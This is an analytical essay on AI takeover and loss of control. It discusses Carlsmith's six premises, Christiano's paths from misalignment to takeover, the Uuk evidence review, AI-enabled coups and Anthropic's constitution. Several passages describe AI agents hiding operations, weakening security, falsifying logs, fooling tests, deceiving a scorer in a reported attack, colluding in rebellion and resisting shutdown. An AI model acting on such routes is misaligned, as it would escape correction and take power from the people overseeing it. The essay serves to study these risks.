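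In the scenario she fears, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the security systems that might find it. They recruit more capable models as the company develops them. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls the company and its future models. If governments and armies have come to depend on those models by then, the group could seize power. These stages would make it harder first to notice the agents, then to find them all, and finally to do without them.

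Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of the first stage, a hidden operation, within about six months of her August post. She does not necessarily expect a takeover by then. Her "50%" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. It may understate what remains, because agents would still have to get from one company's computers to controlling things like power stations and weapons.

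Some of the evidence is more encouraging. The agents often got in one another's way, and a few refused to join the attack or tried to stop it. In OpenAI's later experiments, models became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the instructions and software the company uses in its products. Those results concern how often incidents begin, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people could recover from one involving a system that was better at hiding.

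### The state of the evidence on capability

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control in their strict sense, though the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Since then, the Hugging Face attack and the UK AI Security Institute's findings on social engineering have shown that agents can do more in the real world than anyone had publicly documented by February. But they do not clearly overturn the judgement, because people regained control and the harm and effort involved were bearable.

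In May, after that judgement, METR also published a report on risks from leading AI systems. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, the report found that agents could secretly start limited operations of their own, but that these failed when investigated thoroughly. If so, people who looked carefully could still find and stop such agents in spring 2026.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic review of the underlying experiments. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. For each study, three reviewers asked whether the test measured what it was meant to measure, whether it captured the whole property, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory.

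The reviewers classed a study as speculative if they rated it insufficient on any of the three. If most of its ratings were "caution", its result counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the direction of its findings. If most were "reasonable", the result counted as highly plausible or highly implausible. The reviewers then combined the studies of each property into an overall verdict.

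| Property | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals independently | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making copies of itself without human help | Speculative, because the two studies disagree |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Carrying an unintended goal from training into new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
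| Reward hacking | Getting a good score without doing the task as intended | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown or replacement | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to achieve a goal | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control as a whole is "weakly plausible". They stress that this rating describes the direction and quality of the evidence, not the probability. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but the tests often used artificial prompts, and the models may have been repeating familiar patterns instead of pursuing a goal. Situational awareness is rated highly implausible under stricter scoring, but could be rated weakly plausible under more generous scoring.

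None of the 19 studies received a high rating for how well its results would apply outside the laboratory. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible researcher would let an AI system copy itself across the real internet to see whether people could stop it. The sample could also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than negative ones.

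They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, whether or not the loss is permanent. Their conclusion is therefore about whether AI systems might become hard to control, and does not directly cover whether people could find every copy of a system or keep hospitals open during a shutdown.

The review appeared in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025, before any of the 2026 incidents described here. In the Hugging Face attack, reward hacking had consequences for a real company, which it did not in the laboratory studies. But the attack was a single event in a test with safeguards removed, so it cannot show how often such behaviour would occur in normal use.

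The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. Some of the increase may reflect wider use of AI or more reporting after the July attack. The count also does not measure how many of the incidents people would have struggled to reverse.

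## How takeover differs from alignment failure

Alignment failure concerns the objectives an AI system pursues, while takeover concerns who ends up with power, so either can occur without the other. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test in ways that OpenAI had not intended. This was an alignment failure but not a takeover, because the agents never held power over humanity and people soon stopped them.

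| | No AI takeover | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned to its developers | A translation program translates as its developers intended | Developers build an AI system to rule a country without human oversight, and it does |
| Not aligned to its developers | The contained escape: agents attack another company to cheat on a test, and defenders stop them | The seizure: AI systems with goals that nobody intended take over, and every attempt to stop them fails |

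The rows use the developers' intentions as the standard, and another standard could move a case.

### Misalignment without takeover

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with an AI system's objectives. A system built to make money on the stock market might lose money because it wrongly expects a share price to rise. The loss is unintended, but the system isn't misaligned, because it was pursuing the right objective. Carlsmith compares misalignment to a heat-seeking missile that chases the wrong target and is dangerous because it works well. He admits he has no rigorous way of telling faulty objectives from other faults.

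Most misaligned systems could not take over or would gain nothing by doing so. Some are too weak. Carlsmith imagines a laboratory shutting down an AI system after noticing that it tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. Others could do harm but run on machines that people watch closely and can switch off. Others have goals that a takeover would not serve. Christiano's (2023) alignment workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, mentions systems whose goal is to control one computer for 30 seconds. Such a system might wreck a server, but it would have no reason to seize a government.

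A system can be misaligned for its whole working life and never do anything wrong. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if no physically possible input would lead it to misbehave because of its objectives, and practically aligned if no input it actually receives does so. For example, a bank's AI might be disposed to steal from any account with over a billion dollars and no alarm. If it never came across such an account, it would be practically but not fully aligned. Its developers might still find the fault and correct it before it had any effect.

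### Takeover without misalignment

Carlsmith assumes that developers generally do not intend their systems to lie, steal or resist shutdown. This is usually safe to assume, but some developers might intend an AI system to take power. Suppose the founders of an AI company decide that people are unfit to govern themselves. They build a system to seize a country's government and refuse all later orders, including their own. If it succeeds, it has done what they intended, and everyone in the country, including the founders, has lost power to it.

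An AI system that correctly carries out a ruler's wishes could have a similar effect. A dictator could order a system to govern by his written instructions after his death and to let nobody change them. While he lives, he can cancel the order, so he holds the power. After he dies, the system has the same objectives, but no living person can direct it. Carlsmith's broad definition of takeover, which depends on who ends up with power, covers this case. Bales's definition may not, since it is debatable whether a system that inherits power has seized it.

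Some developers might expect a takeover without wanting one. Carlsmith discusses designers who think a system may well seek power and deploy it anyway. He counts its power-seeking as unintended, but concedes that this choice isn't particularly principled. Calling it unintended seems right as a description of the system, because its objectives are not the ones the designers wanted. But that doesn't excuse the designers, just as hoping to miss everyone doesn't excuse a driver who speeds through a village.

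An aligned system could also build a misaligned successor by mistake. Carlsmith does not count such a mistake as a fault in the first system's alignment. The developers might therefore test the first system thoroughly, find nothing wrong with its objectives, and still lose power to its successor.

### Malfunction as a separate cause

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction, and developers would struggle to rule out every malfunction in advance even if they had solved alignment. Stix and colleagues therefore want society to keep any such vulnerability permanently in check with strict testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

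Suppose an AI system guards a national electricity grid against intruders. A fault corrupts its list of staff, so it treats the real operators as intruders and locks them out. The system still has the objective its developers gave it, but it is acting on wrong information. If it also controls the backup equipment, the lockout may be as hard for the operators to reverse as a deliberate one.

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to stop anyone cleaning it. Many malfunctions would resemble contamination in this way. The grid system is harder to classify because it would defend itself against people it misidentified as attackers. But if an engineer managed to correct the staff list, the system would let the operators back in. A misaligned system that aimed to keep control of the grid would have a reason to prevent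 the correction.

Malfunctions can cause even an aligned system to escape control, possibly for a long time. They seem much less likely to cause a takeover of humanity, because seizing and holding power would probably take a long series of well-chosen steps, which a random fault is unlikely to produce.

### Does alignment guarantee control?

Uuk and colleagues call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. They say developer-alignment is "sufficient but not necessary for control".

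Alignment failure doesn't have to lead to takeover, because people can sometimes control a misaligned system by other means. Carlsmith considers limiting a system's capabilities and controlling the circumstances in which it operates, as well as shaping its objectives. For example, a developer might keep a system off the internet or have people check its work. Uuk and colleagues write that researchers dispute whether any such measures would be enough for a highly capable system.

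The claim that alignment is sufficient is harder to defend. The founders who built an AI to rule got a system that was aligned with them but that they could not control. Uuk and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they say, drawing on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that fully delegating decisions to AI would lead to a loss of control. They exclude such delegation from their study. But some developers might intend to delegate fully, and a system that carried out their intention would be aligned and beyond their control.

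One possible defence is to require that an aligned system adjust when its developers' wishes change. Carlsmith describes Christiano's idea of intent alignment, under which a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Suppose a farmer wants as many apples as possible. One system has the goal of producing apples. Another is trying to do what the farmer wants, and believes the farmer wants apples. If the farmer comes to want oranges instead, the first system keeps producing apples and the second switches to oranges. Developers would find the second kind much easier to control.

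Even this second kind can escape control if its developers want it to. Suppose that in January developers put a system in charge of a country's courts and, to prevent bribery, tell it to ignore any later orders from them. In June it starts passing absurd sentences, and the developers order it to stop. It can obey only by breaking the January order. If it refuses, it is doing what they wanted in January, but they have lost control of it. Yampolskiy's example command "Disobey me" raises a similar difficulty, since no system can fully obey it.

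Alignment to developers is sufficient for control only if the developers intend to keep control and the system is competent enough to follow their orders. Even then, the control belongs to the developers. Uuk and colleagues point out that a developer-aligned system may refuse its users' instructions, so alignment can leave users with less control.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report sets out what has become a standard argument from misalignment to permanent takeover. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

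| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand how power would help them | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
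| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. The figures for the separate premises are best read as Carlsmith's careful judgment in 2021, when GPT-3 was his example of an advanced language model.

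Carlsmith's third premise concerns misalignment as a technical difficulty, and the fourth concerns misaligned behavior by deployed systems. Only the fifth concerns permanent disempowerment. On Carlsmith's original figures, the chance that the first four premises all hold is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 13.5%, and the chance that the fifth holds as well is about 5.4%. The difference, about 8%, is the chance that misaligned AI does enormous damage but does not permanently disempower humanity. In 2021, then, Carlsmith thought that humans would more likely than not keep or regain power even after such a disaster.

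*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise lists misaligned power-seeking and permanent disempowerment as separate claims. Other versions of the argument make this distinction easier to miss. Uuk and colleagues summarise one, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, as four premises: AI capable of disempowering humanity is feasible by 2100, people will build it, it will be misaligned, and misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. The first premise already includes the AI's ability to succeed, and none of the four, as summarised, separately addresses whether humans could recover.

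Carlsmith's fifth premise also combines two claims, that AI systems disempower nearly everyone and that they do so permanently. His 40% would fit an 80% chance of disempowerment and a 50% chance that it lasts, or a 42% chance of disempowerment that is almost sure to last. Under the first forecast, half of takeovers would be temporary, so preparing to recover from one would be well worth the effort.

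Carlsmith argues that the fourth premise could hold even if nobody wanted to deploy a system that was going to seize power. He agrees that developers would not deploy one that behaved badly in tests, but he is concerned about systems that behave well in tests and are extremely useful. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees do not care about humans and would seize power if that got them more food, but in a pandemic governments would still be under great pressure to use them.

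### How much power would a misaligned system want?

An AI system with the wrong objectives might seek only a little power. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some steps in the argument that it will, and partly because he expects people to act against the danger. He also suggests that developers with imperfect control over a system's goals might still be able to instil a minimal respect for humans, or that training might teach a system to avoid certain means whatever its ends, as a person might refuse to kill for money. Bales doesn't claim to know that any of this will happen. He thinks extreme predictions need strong evidence, and that because the arguments for a takeover are speculative, we have reason to doubt that one will happen.

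Carlsmith's argument could still hold if most deployed systems had modest aims, because it requires only that some seek power on a large scale. But if only a few did, well-behaved systems could help people stop them, and the fifth premise would be harder to defend.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is likely. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Turner and others about agents that learn from rewards. For most ways of assigning the rewards, the best policy is to seek power by keeping a range of options open.

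In a simplified example, a robot stands at a fork where the left path leads to an off switch and the right path leads to a corridor with nine rooms. If we give each of the ten destinations a reward at random, the best one will be a room nine times out of ten. The best policy will therefore usually avoid the off switch, even if the robot has no fear of death.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not establish the conclusions about danger that people draw from them. Gaps in the robot example illustrate the difficulty. Developers do not choose rewards at random, and could put the largest one at the off switch. A trained system may not follow the best policy for its rewards, or pursue reward at all. An agent can also keep its own options open without taking options away from others, as a student does when she puts off choosing a career.

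These gaps matter less for Carlsmith's argument than for those that rest on a theorem, because he deliberately avoids relying on models in which an agent maximises a mathematical function. His looser claim, that power helps with many objectives, is harder to refute but less useful for predicting how often capable systems would seek power, or how much of it.

### Christiano's path from misalignment to takeover

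Christiano's account helps explain why a misaligned system might try to take power from everyone and keep it. He starts from a world in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Few people understand the details, and AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Christiano thinks AI systems in such a world could probably disempower humanity if all of them tried. He expects this even in good futures, where the systems would not try. In February 2023, by contrast, he thought people would probably have been all right if every existing deep-learning system had turned against them.

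When people cannot judge how a system makes its decisions, they train it on results. They measure and score the outcomes of its actions, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system may learn to do good work or to corrupt the measurements.

Christiano describes a range of ways an AI system could get a higher score than it deserves. It could flatter the person who scores it, write code that fools the tests, create false logs to hide its errors, or take over a server so that nobody can find out what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems could disempower humanity together, and then no one could ever correct the scores.

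An AI system that cheats to get a high score may still fail, because people who discover a false log a month later can give it a low score. If the system cares about the scores that people finally assign, its safest way of cheating is one that people can never undo. A temporary takeover would be a bad strategy for such a system, because people who regained power could mark it down. Misalignment and permanence are still separate claims, but here the misaligned goal gives the system a motive to make its takeover permanent. A system that wanted to control a computer for 30 seconds would have no such motive.

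Christiano describes a second route, in which training produces a system with an unrelated goal, such as survival or making paper clips. The system might perform well in training so that nobody changes its goal, and then seize power once it could. He calls his conclusions somewhat speculative and puts the probability of these outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. He also thinks that if these problems are real, researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance.

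### Correcting early failures

If misaligned systems cause trouble while they are still weak, people may learn enough to prevent a takeover later. Carlsmith calls such episodes "warning shots". His 2021 examples included AI systems breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorised access to resources. The agents did both in July 2026. He thinks people might respond with recalls, laws, treaties and worldwide bans on some systems. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents, and people have so far held back from cloning humans.

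But Carlsmith doubts that warnings will be enough. People may notice a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so there may be fewer warnings even if the systems are no safer. And some developers may carry on anyway, for profit or to keep up with rivals. He points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still a problem when he wrote.

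Christiano worries that correcting an AI system may teach it the wrong lesson. If a system breaks a server and its developers train it not to do that again, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave only when nobody can correct it afterwards. Both lessons are consistent with the training, and he doesn't know which one a system would learn.

Asked whether AI systems might first take over a single country, such as North Korea, Christiano said that local failures could be very good evidence, but that he would be surprised to see a warning as large as the takeover of a whole country. He expects smaller incidents, which people will need more imagination to connect with a takeover. If developers used a failed takeover as a training example of what not to do, systems might learn that the attempt had been too small.

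### Competing AI systems

A misaligned AI system that sought power would face rivals and practical limits. Carlsmith expects the world to have much better defences by then than it did in 2021, some run by AI systems that behave well. If the system wanted more computer chips than it could steal or buy, it might need a factory, which costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide.

A takeover could happen without one AI system defeating all the rest. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them, even though no single person or government rules the world. Humans could likewise have almost no say among many AI systems that compete fiercely with one another.

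Christiano adds that the systems might all fail at once. Systems trained in similar ways may have similar faults. Each would behave well as long as the others would stop it from rebelling, but would have a reason to join a rebellion once it expected one to succeed. He compares this to a human coup or revolt.

Suppose there are 100 misaligned systems, and a takeover succeeds if at least 60 take part. Each system will join only if it expects at least 59 others to join. If every system expects the others not to join, none does, and humans see 100 well-behaved systems. The same systems, with the same objectives, would all join if each expected the others to.

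Christiano suggests that a war or other shock could weaken human control enough to move the systems from the first situation into the second. If the number of rebels needed fell from 60 to 20, a few early rebels might persuade the rest that the attempt would work. Developers might make AI systems less likely to fail together by carefully varying how they train them, but only if the variations affected the relevant faults.

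Competition could also end with humans sharing power. Carlsmith considers cases where people cannot remove a misaligned system, or are unwilling to do what removing it would take, and reach a compromise with it. Humans would then have failed to correct the misalignment but would still hold some power. He thinks this would already be dire and might not last, because a system with long-term goals would have reasons to keep increasing its share of power.

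### The seizure and the kind government

When misaligned AI systems seize power, the event is both an alignment failure and a takeover, but the misalignment does not show that humans cannot recover. Systems with the same goals and a weakness that engineers could exploit to regain control would be just as misaligned, but their takeover would be temporary.

The kind government is harder to classify because the test case doesn't specify how the AI systems came to rule. If their developers intended them to rule and never step down, they are aligned with their developers. If their developers built them to give advice and they took power instead, they are misaligned, however well they treat people. Citizens' lives might be exactly the same in both cases.

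A misaligned system could be kind if its developers had bad intentions. For example, a system that greedy developers built to enrich themselves might turn out to care about everyone. Carlsmith would not count on it. He notes that an AI trained to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, which counts against some people's hope that all sufficiently intelligent systems will come to share the right values.

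Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that solving the alignment problem would not make benevolent AI rule acceptable. The AI could still interfere in people's choices without having to respect their interests, which Pettit counts as domination even if the interference never happens. Sparrow argues that even if the AI acted only for people's benefit, or only after asking them what they wanted, they would be unfree unless they could contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. He thinks even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm them would not be enough, because it could still harm them if it wanted to.

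So whether the kind government is an alignment failure depends on whose intentions count. It is not a failure by the standard of developers who wanted a permanent AI ruler, but it is by the standard of citizens who want to be able to dismiss their rulers.

Suppose instead that every citizen is content with the kind government and wants it to stay forever. The systems are then doing what the citizens want, but they would not resign if the citizens changed their minds, as systems trying to do whatever the citizens wanted would. The government stays aligned with its citizens only if they never change their minds and their children never disagree with them.

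Sparrow's objection would apply even while everyone was content. Carlsmith's position is less absolute. He allows that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but he wants humans to choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. If citizens knowingly elected a permanent government, that might meet his condition for the people who voted, but their grandchildren would live under it without having been asked.

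## How takeover differs from misuse, and where AI that obeys only its creators belongs

The word "misuse" describes a person's intention but doesn't specify the outcome. Someone who misuses AI might rob a bank, seize a country or release a system that nobody can stop. In two of the six test cases, the coup and the lawful makers, AI systems do what a few people want and everyone else loses power. These cases are hard to classify because nobody has lost control of the AI.

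### Classifications by cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Using AI to fake a video and disrupt an election is misuse, while a crash caused by a self-driving car misreading the road is an accident. They argue that this division leaves out a third kind of cause, in which a technology changes people's situation and pushes them towards bad decisions.

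Their example is the First World War. On one well-known but still debated interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this the structural perspective, which means asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. Arresting a hacker prevents his attack, but if one government in 1914 had been more patient, the others would still have had the same mobilization timetables.

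An apparent accident can also have structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

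Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into four groups, which are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A mistake is harm that the AI system did not know it would cause, as when a system running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs repair. Structural risks are harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. Shah and colleagues list more stable dictatorships and a gradual loss of human control among these.

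A coup by the head of an AI company fits none of the four groups well. Misuse, as Shah and colleagues define it, goes against the developer's intent, but here the developer intends the coup. The AI isn't misaligned or mistaken, because it knows what it is doing and its developer wants it done. The harm isn't structural either, because stopping one person might prevent it. Shah and colleagues say that their groups are not exhaustive, so this gap doesn't contradict their account.

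Many of the proposed defences against misuse keep dangerous capabilities away from outsiders, for example by vetting users and watching for suspicious requests. An AI company's chief executive doesn't need to get past these defences. Another proposal, limiting how many people can access a model's weights without anyone else's agreement, would help against insiders too.

Negligence is also hard to classify as either accident or misuse. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader suggests that much of the danger may come from disasters caused by negligence. A company that ignores warnings and releases a dangerous system has not misused it, but "accident" may sound too forgiving. Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The dispute is about who deserves blame, which doesn't determine who holds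 power afterwards or whether anyone can take it back.

### Where misuse can lead

Suppose three people each obtain the same highly capable AI agent and intend to do harm with it.

The first is a criminal who uses the agent to encrypt a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The hospital restores the records from backups within two weeks. This is misuse with a limited outcome, and it involves no takeover.

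In the second case, a defence minister uses the agent to take command of the army's drones and remove the government. The agent obeys the minister throughout, so this is a human takeover. Whether it is permanent depends on what the minister's opponents can still do.

The third person thinks humans should no longer be in charge. He tells the agent to copy itself, earn money to pay for its own computing, and ignore all further instructions, including his. If it succeeds and spreads too widely for anyone to remove, nobody controls it, and he can't stop it even if he changes his mind an hour later. The agent is doing what he asked, so this is misuse and a loss of control without misalignment between the agent and the person who released it.

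People might also release such an agent without wanting to hurt anyone. A hobbyist might be curious how long it could survive and expect it to fail within a day. This would not be misuse if misuse means deliberate harm, but the agent could be identical to one released to cause harm, and just as hard to remove.

Motive matters more for prevention. Training a system to follow its user's instructions more faithfully would not stop the third person, because he needs an agent that obeys him. Training it to refuse instructions like his might stop him, as long as he could not undo the training.

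Most attempts to release an agent deliberately would probably fail, since the agent would still have to find computers, pay for them and avoid the people trying to delete it. But these attempts could be more dangerous than an escape, because a person who wants the agent to survive can help it at the start by giving it money or hiding copies where investigators would not look.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

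*AI-enabled coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize a state, including an established democracy. The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, a level AI was far from reaching at the time.

The first is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader and replaces soldiers and officials who might have refused orders. The leader need not have been planning a coup when the AI systems arrived. In one of the report's scenarios, a country rushes to buy military robots during a crisis with a rival. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, and the robots later carry out an illegal order.

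The second is secret loyalty. Suppose a company's AI systems do most of the work of designing its next model. Its chief executive could order them to make that model secretly loyal to him, and that model could make its successor loyal to him too, without any other human knowing. Several generations later, an army might deploy robots that pass every security test and then join a coup.

Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. These models show that hidden goals are possible, but not that such goals would stay hidden through years of military testing by people looking for them. The report argues that detection could be very difficult if the company's technology were far ahead of the inspectors'.

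The third route is exclusive access to very capable AI. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A few executives who kept such a system to themselves could use it to develop weapons without human engineers, who might alert the public. They could also hack into robots the army already owned. They might not need most of the army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

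These routes can reinforce one another. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist could use it to work out which robots to buy and how to get round the constitution.

All three depend on AI that may not arrive, and the first two also require governments or armies to put it in important positions. The report says the danger would be greater with a single leading AI project, but still serious with several. It recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup.

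How much the first recommendation helps depends on how many robots a coup needs. Suppose an army buys a quarter of its robots from each of four suppliers, and a plotter has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each supplier. If a coup needs half the robots, the plotter must corrupt at least two suppliers, and the chance of that is about 5%. With a single supplier it would be 10%. But if a coup needs only a quarter of the robots, corrupting one supplier is enough, and the chance rises to about 34%. More suppliers are therefore safer only if the loyal robots can and will fight the disloyal ones.

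Coups of this kind do not require AI that is aligned with the plotters. According to *AI-enabled coups*, plotters might unknowingly rely on AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and the coup might succeed for a while before the systems took power themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think catastrophic misuse seems to need AI that is aligned well enough for its operators to direct it reliably. Both claims can be true, because a system that is pretending to be loyal may follow its operators' directions reliably until it tries to take power.

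### AI that works as its makers intend

In an aligned-to-creators outcome, powerful AI does what its makers want, and they decide what happens rather than humanity at large. They could gain this power lawfully or through a coup. They might be cruel or sincerely try to govern for everyone's benefit. If they do not intend harm, it is odd to call what they are doing misuse, even though nobody else has any say.

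Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human can be trusted with so much power. They also point out that the people in control could use AI to manipulate a population into willingly accepting them as leaders. An election victory would then be weak evidence that voters had freely chosen to be ruled this way.

Whether such an outcome counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* requires AI to be outside anyone's control, which excludes this case because the creators control the AI. A definition based on whether humanity could recover power might include it, if "humanity" meant most people rather than any human being.

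There are good reasons not to count AI that obeys only its creators as AI takeover. Preventing it takes different work, since better alignment might only make an AI system more useful to a tyrant. Recovery also differs, since somebody can still tell the AI to stop. And if every arrangement that leaves most people without power counted as a loss of control over AI, the term would cover many ordinary dictatorships that use computers.

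But leaving it out can make a dangerous situation look safe. Suppose inspectors certify that a company's AI follows every instruction it receives, and a minister concludes that the country has solved the problem of control. If only three people can give those instructions, and the AI runs the army, the other citizens may have permanently lost any influence over their government even though the AI is working properly.

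The simplest solution is to keep "loss of control" for AI systems that nobody can direct, and to ask separately who can recover power. AI that obeys only its creators would then produce a form of human rule that everyone except the rulers might be unable to reverse. If the rulers count as part of humanity, almost any such outcome is technically reversible, because they could always give up their power, but that is not very useful to the people they rule.

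### Anthropic's statement on takeover

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Carlsmith, who wrote the 2021 report on power-seeking AI, was one of its two lead authors. Anthropic names two kinds of global takeover among the outcomes it would consider most catastrophic. One is a takeover by AI systems whose goals are contrary to humanity's. The other is a group of people using AI to seize power "illegitimately and non-collaboratively", and Anthropic says this group could include its own employees or the company itself. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) reports that Claude must also not "kill or disempower" humanity.

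Guarding against these two dangers seems to require opposite qualities in an AI. An AI that always obeys is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to someone planning a coup. One that acts on its own judgement might refuse to help the plotters, but it might also decide to overrule everyone else.

Anthropic's answer distinguishes refusing to do something from resisting control. For now, it wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical principles. This means Claude should not actively undermine people with the proper authority when, for example, they tell it to stop. It does not require blind obedience, even to Anthropic. Claude could refuse to plan a coup, but if people with that authority then switched it off, it should not resist.

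If every model behaved this way, plotters would lose the obedient workforce they needed. A plotter inside an AI company might respond by retraining the model to be less scrupulous. The model would then have to judge whether that person had proper authority over it, and the plotter would presumably try to make the order look routine. People therefore still have to check who is allowed to retrain the model.

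One reader in an online discussion of *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer what they describe as OpenAI's approach of making models simply follow orders. These people worry that a model with long-term goals of its own might conclude that it had to subvert human control for the greater good. The reader suspects that obedient models will end up with long-term goals too, because people will include them in instructions. If so, obedience would not remove the danger of AI takeover, and it would give the model no reason to refuse someone plotting a takeover.

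Anthropic also acknowledges limits to the constitution. Training is imperfect, so Claude may not behave as the company intends. The constitution is also written for models on general release, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, objects that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the American military. Claude's right to refuse, like that of a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, would therefore be missing in military use, where it might matter most.

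The same article describes a February 2026 dispute in which the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one of which ruled out fully autonomous weapons. The safeguard in that case was the company's willingness to refuse a powerful customer, and different managers might not have refused.

### Would human takeover be worse than AI takeover?

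Many people assume that if someone has to take over the world, it had better be a human. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans the other way, in what he calls a rough research note for Forethought. His argument has four main premises:

1. By human moral standards, future AI systems will on average be better than a randomly chosen person.
2. An AI system that seizes power will be worse than the average AI system, but perhaps not enormously worse.
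3. A person who seizes power will probably be much worse than the average person.
4. An AI system capable of taking over will make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler.

#### Are AI systems nicer than people?

Davidson supports the first premise by comparing what humans and AI systems are rewarded for. Human evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. Society punishes some bad behaviour, but it can't watch people all the time or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI system far more closely during training and reward it for kindness and honesty. He thinks this has already produced models that are more patient and less selfish than most people.

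In the discussion beneath *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader replied that AI models like Claude are only acting nice. On this view, the polite Claude that people talk to is a character played by an underlying system that could play a nasty one just as well. Another reader asked what it would mean to say that someone is only playing a role if he plays it in every relevant situation. That is a fair question about ordinary conversations, but nobody has seen how any AI behaves once it rules the world.

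A more serious objection is that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good aims, because a capable system that wanted power would also behave well until it had gained some.

Davidson himself also raises the difficulty that developers may increasingly train AI systems on long automated tasks, such as writing software, where they are rewarded for success and not for kindness. Systems trained this way might want to get things done and care little about people. He expects them to keep some good values, but thinks they might waste much of the future. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 give this worry some support, since they deceived a scorer to pass a test.

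#### What a takeover tells us about the AI

Even if most AI systems were kind, the ones that seized power might not be. Davidson stresses that people should compare the sort of AI that would take over with the sort of human who would.

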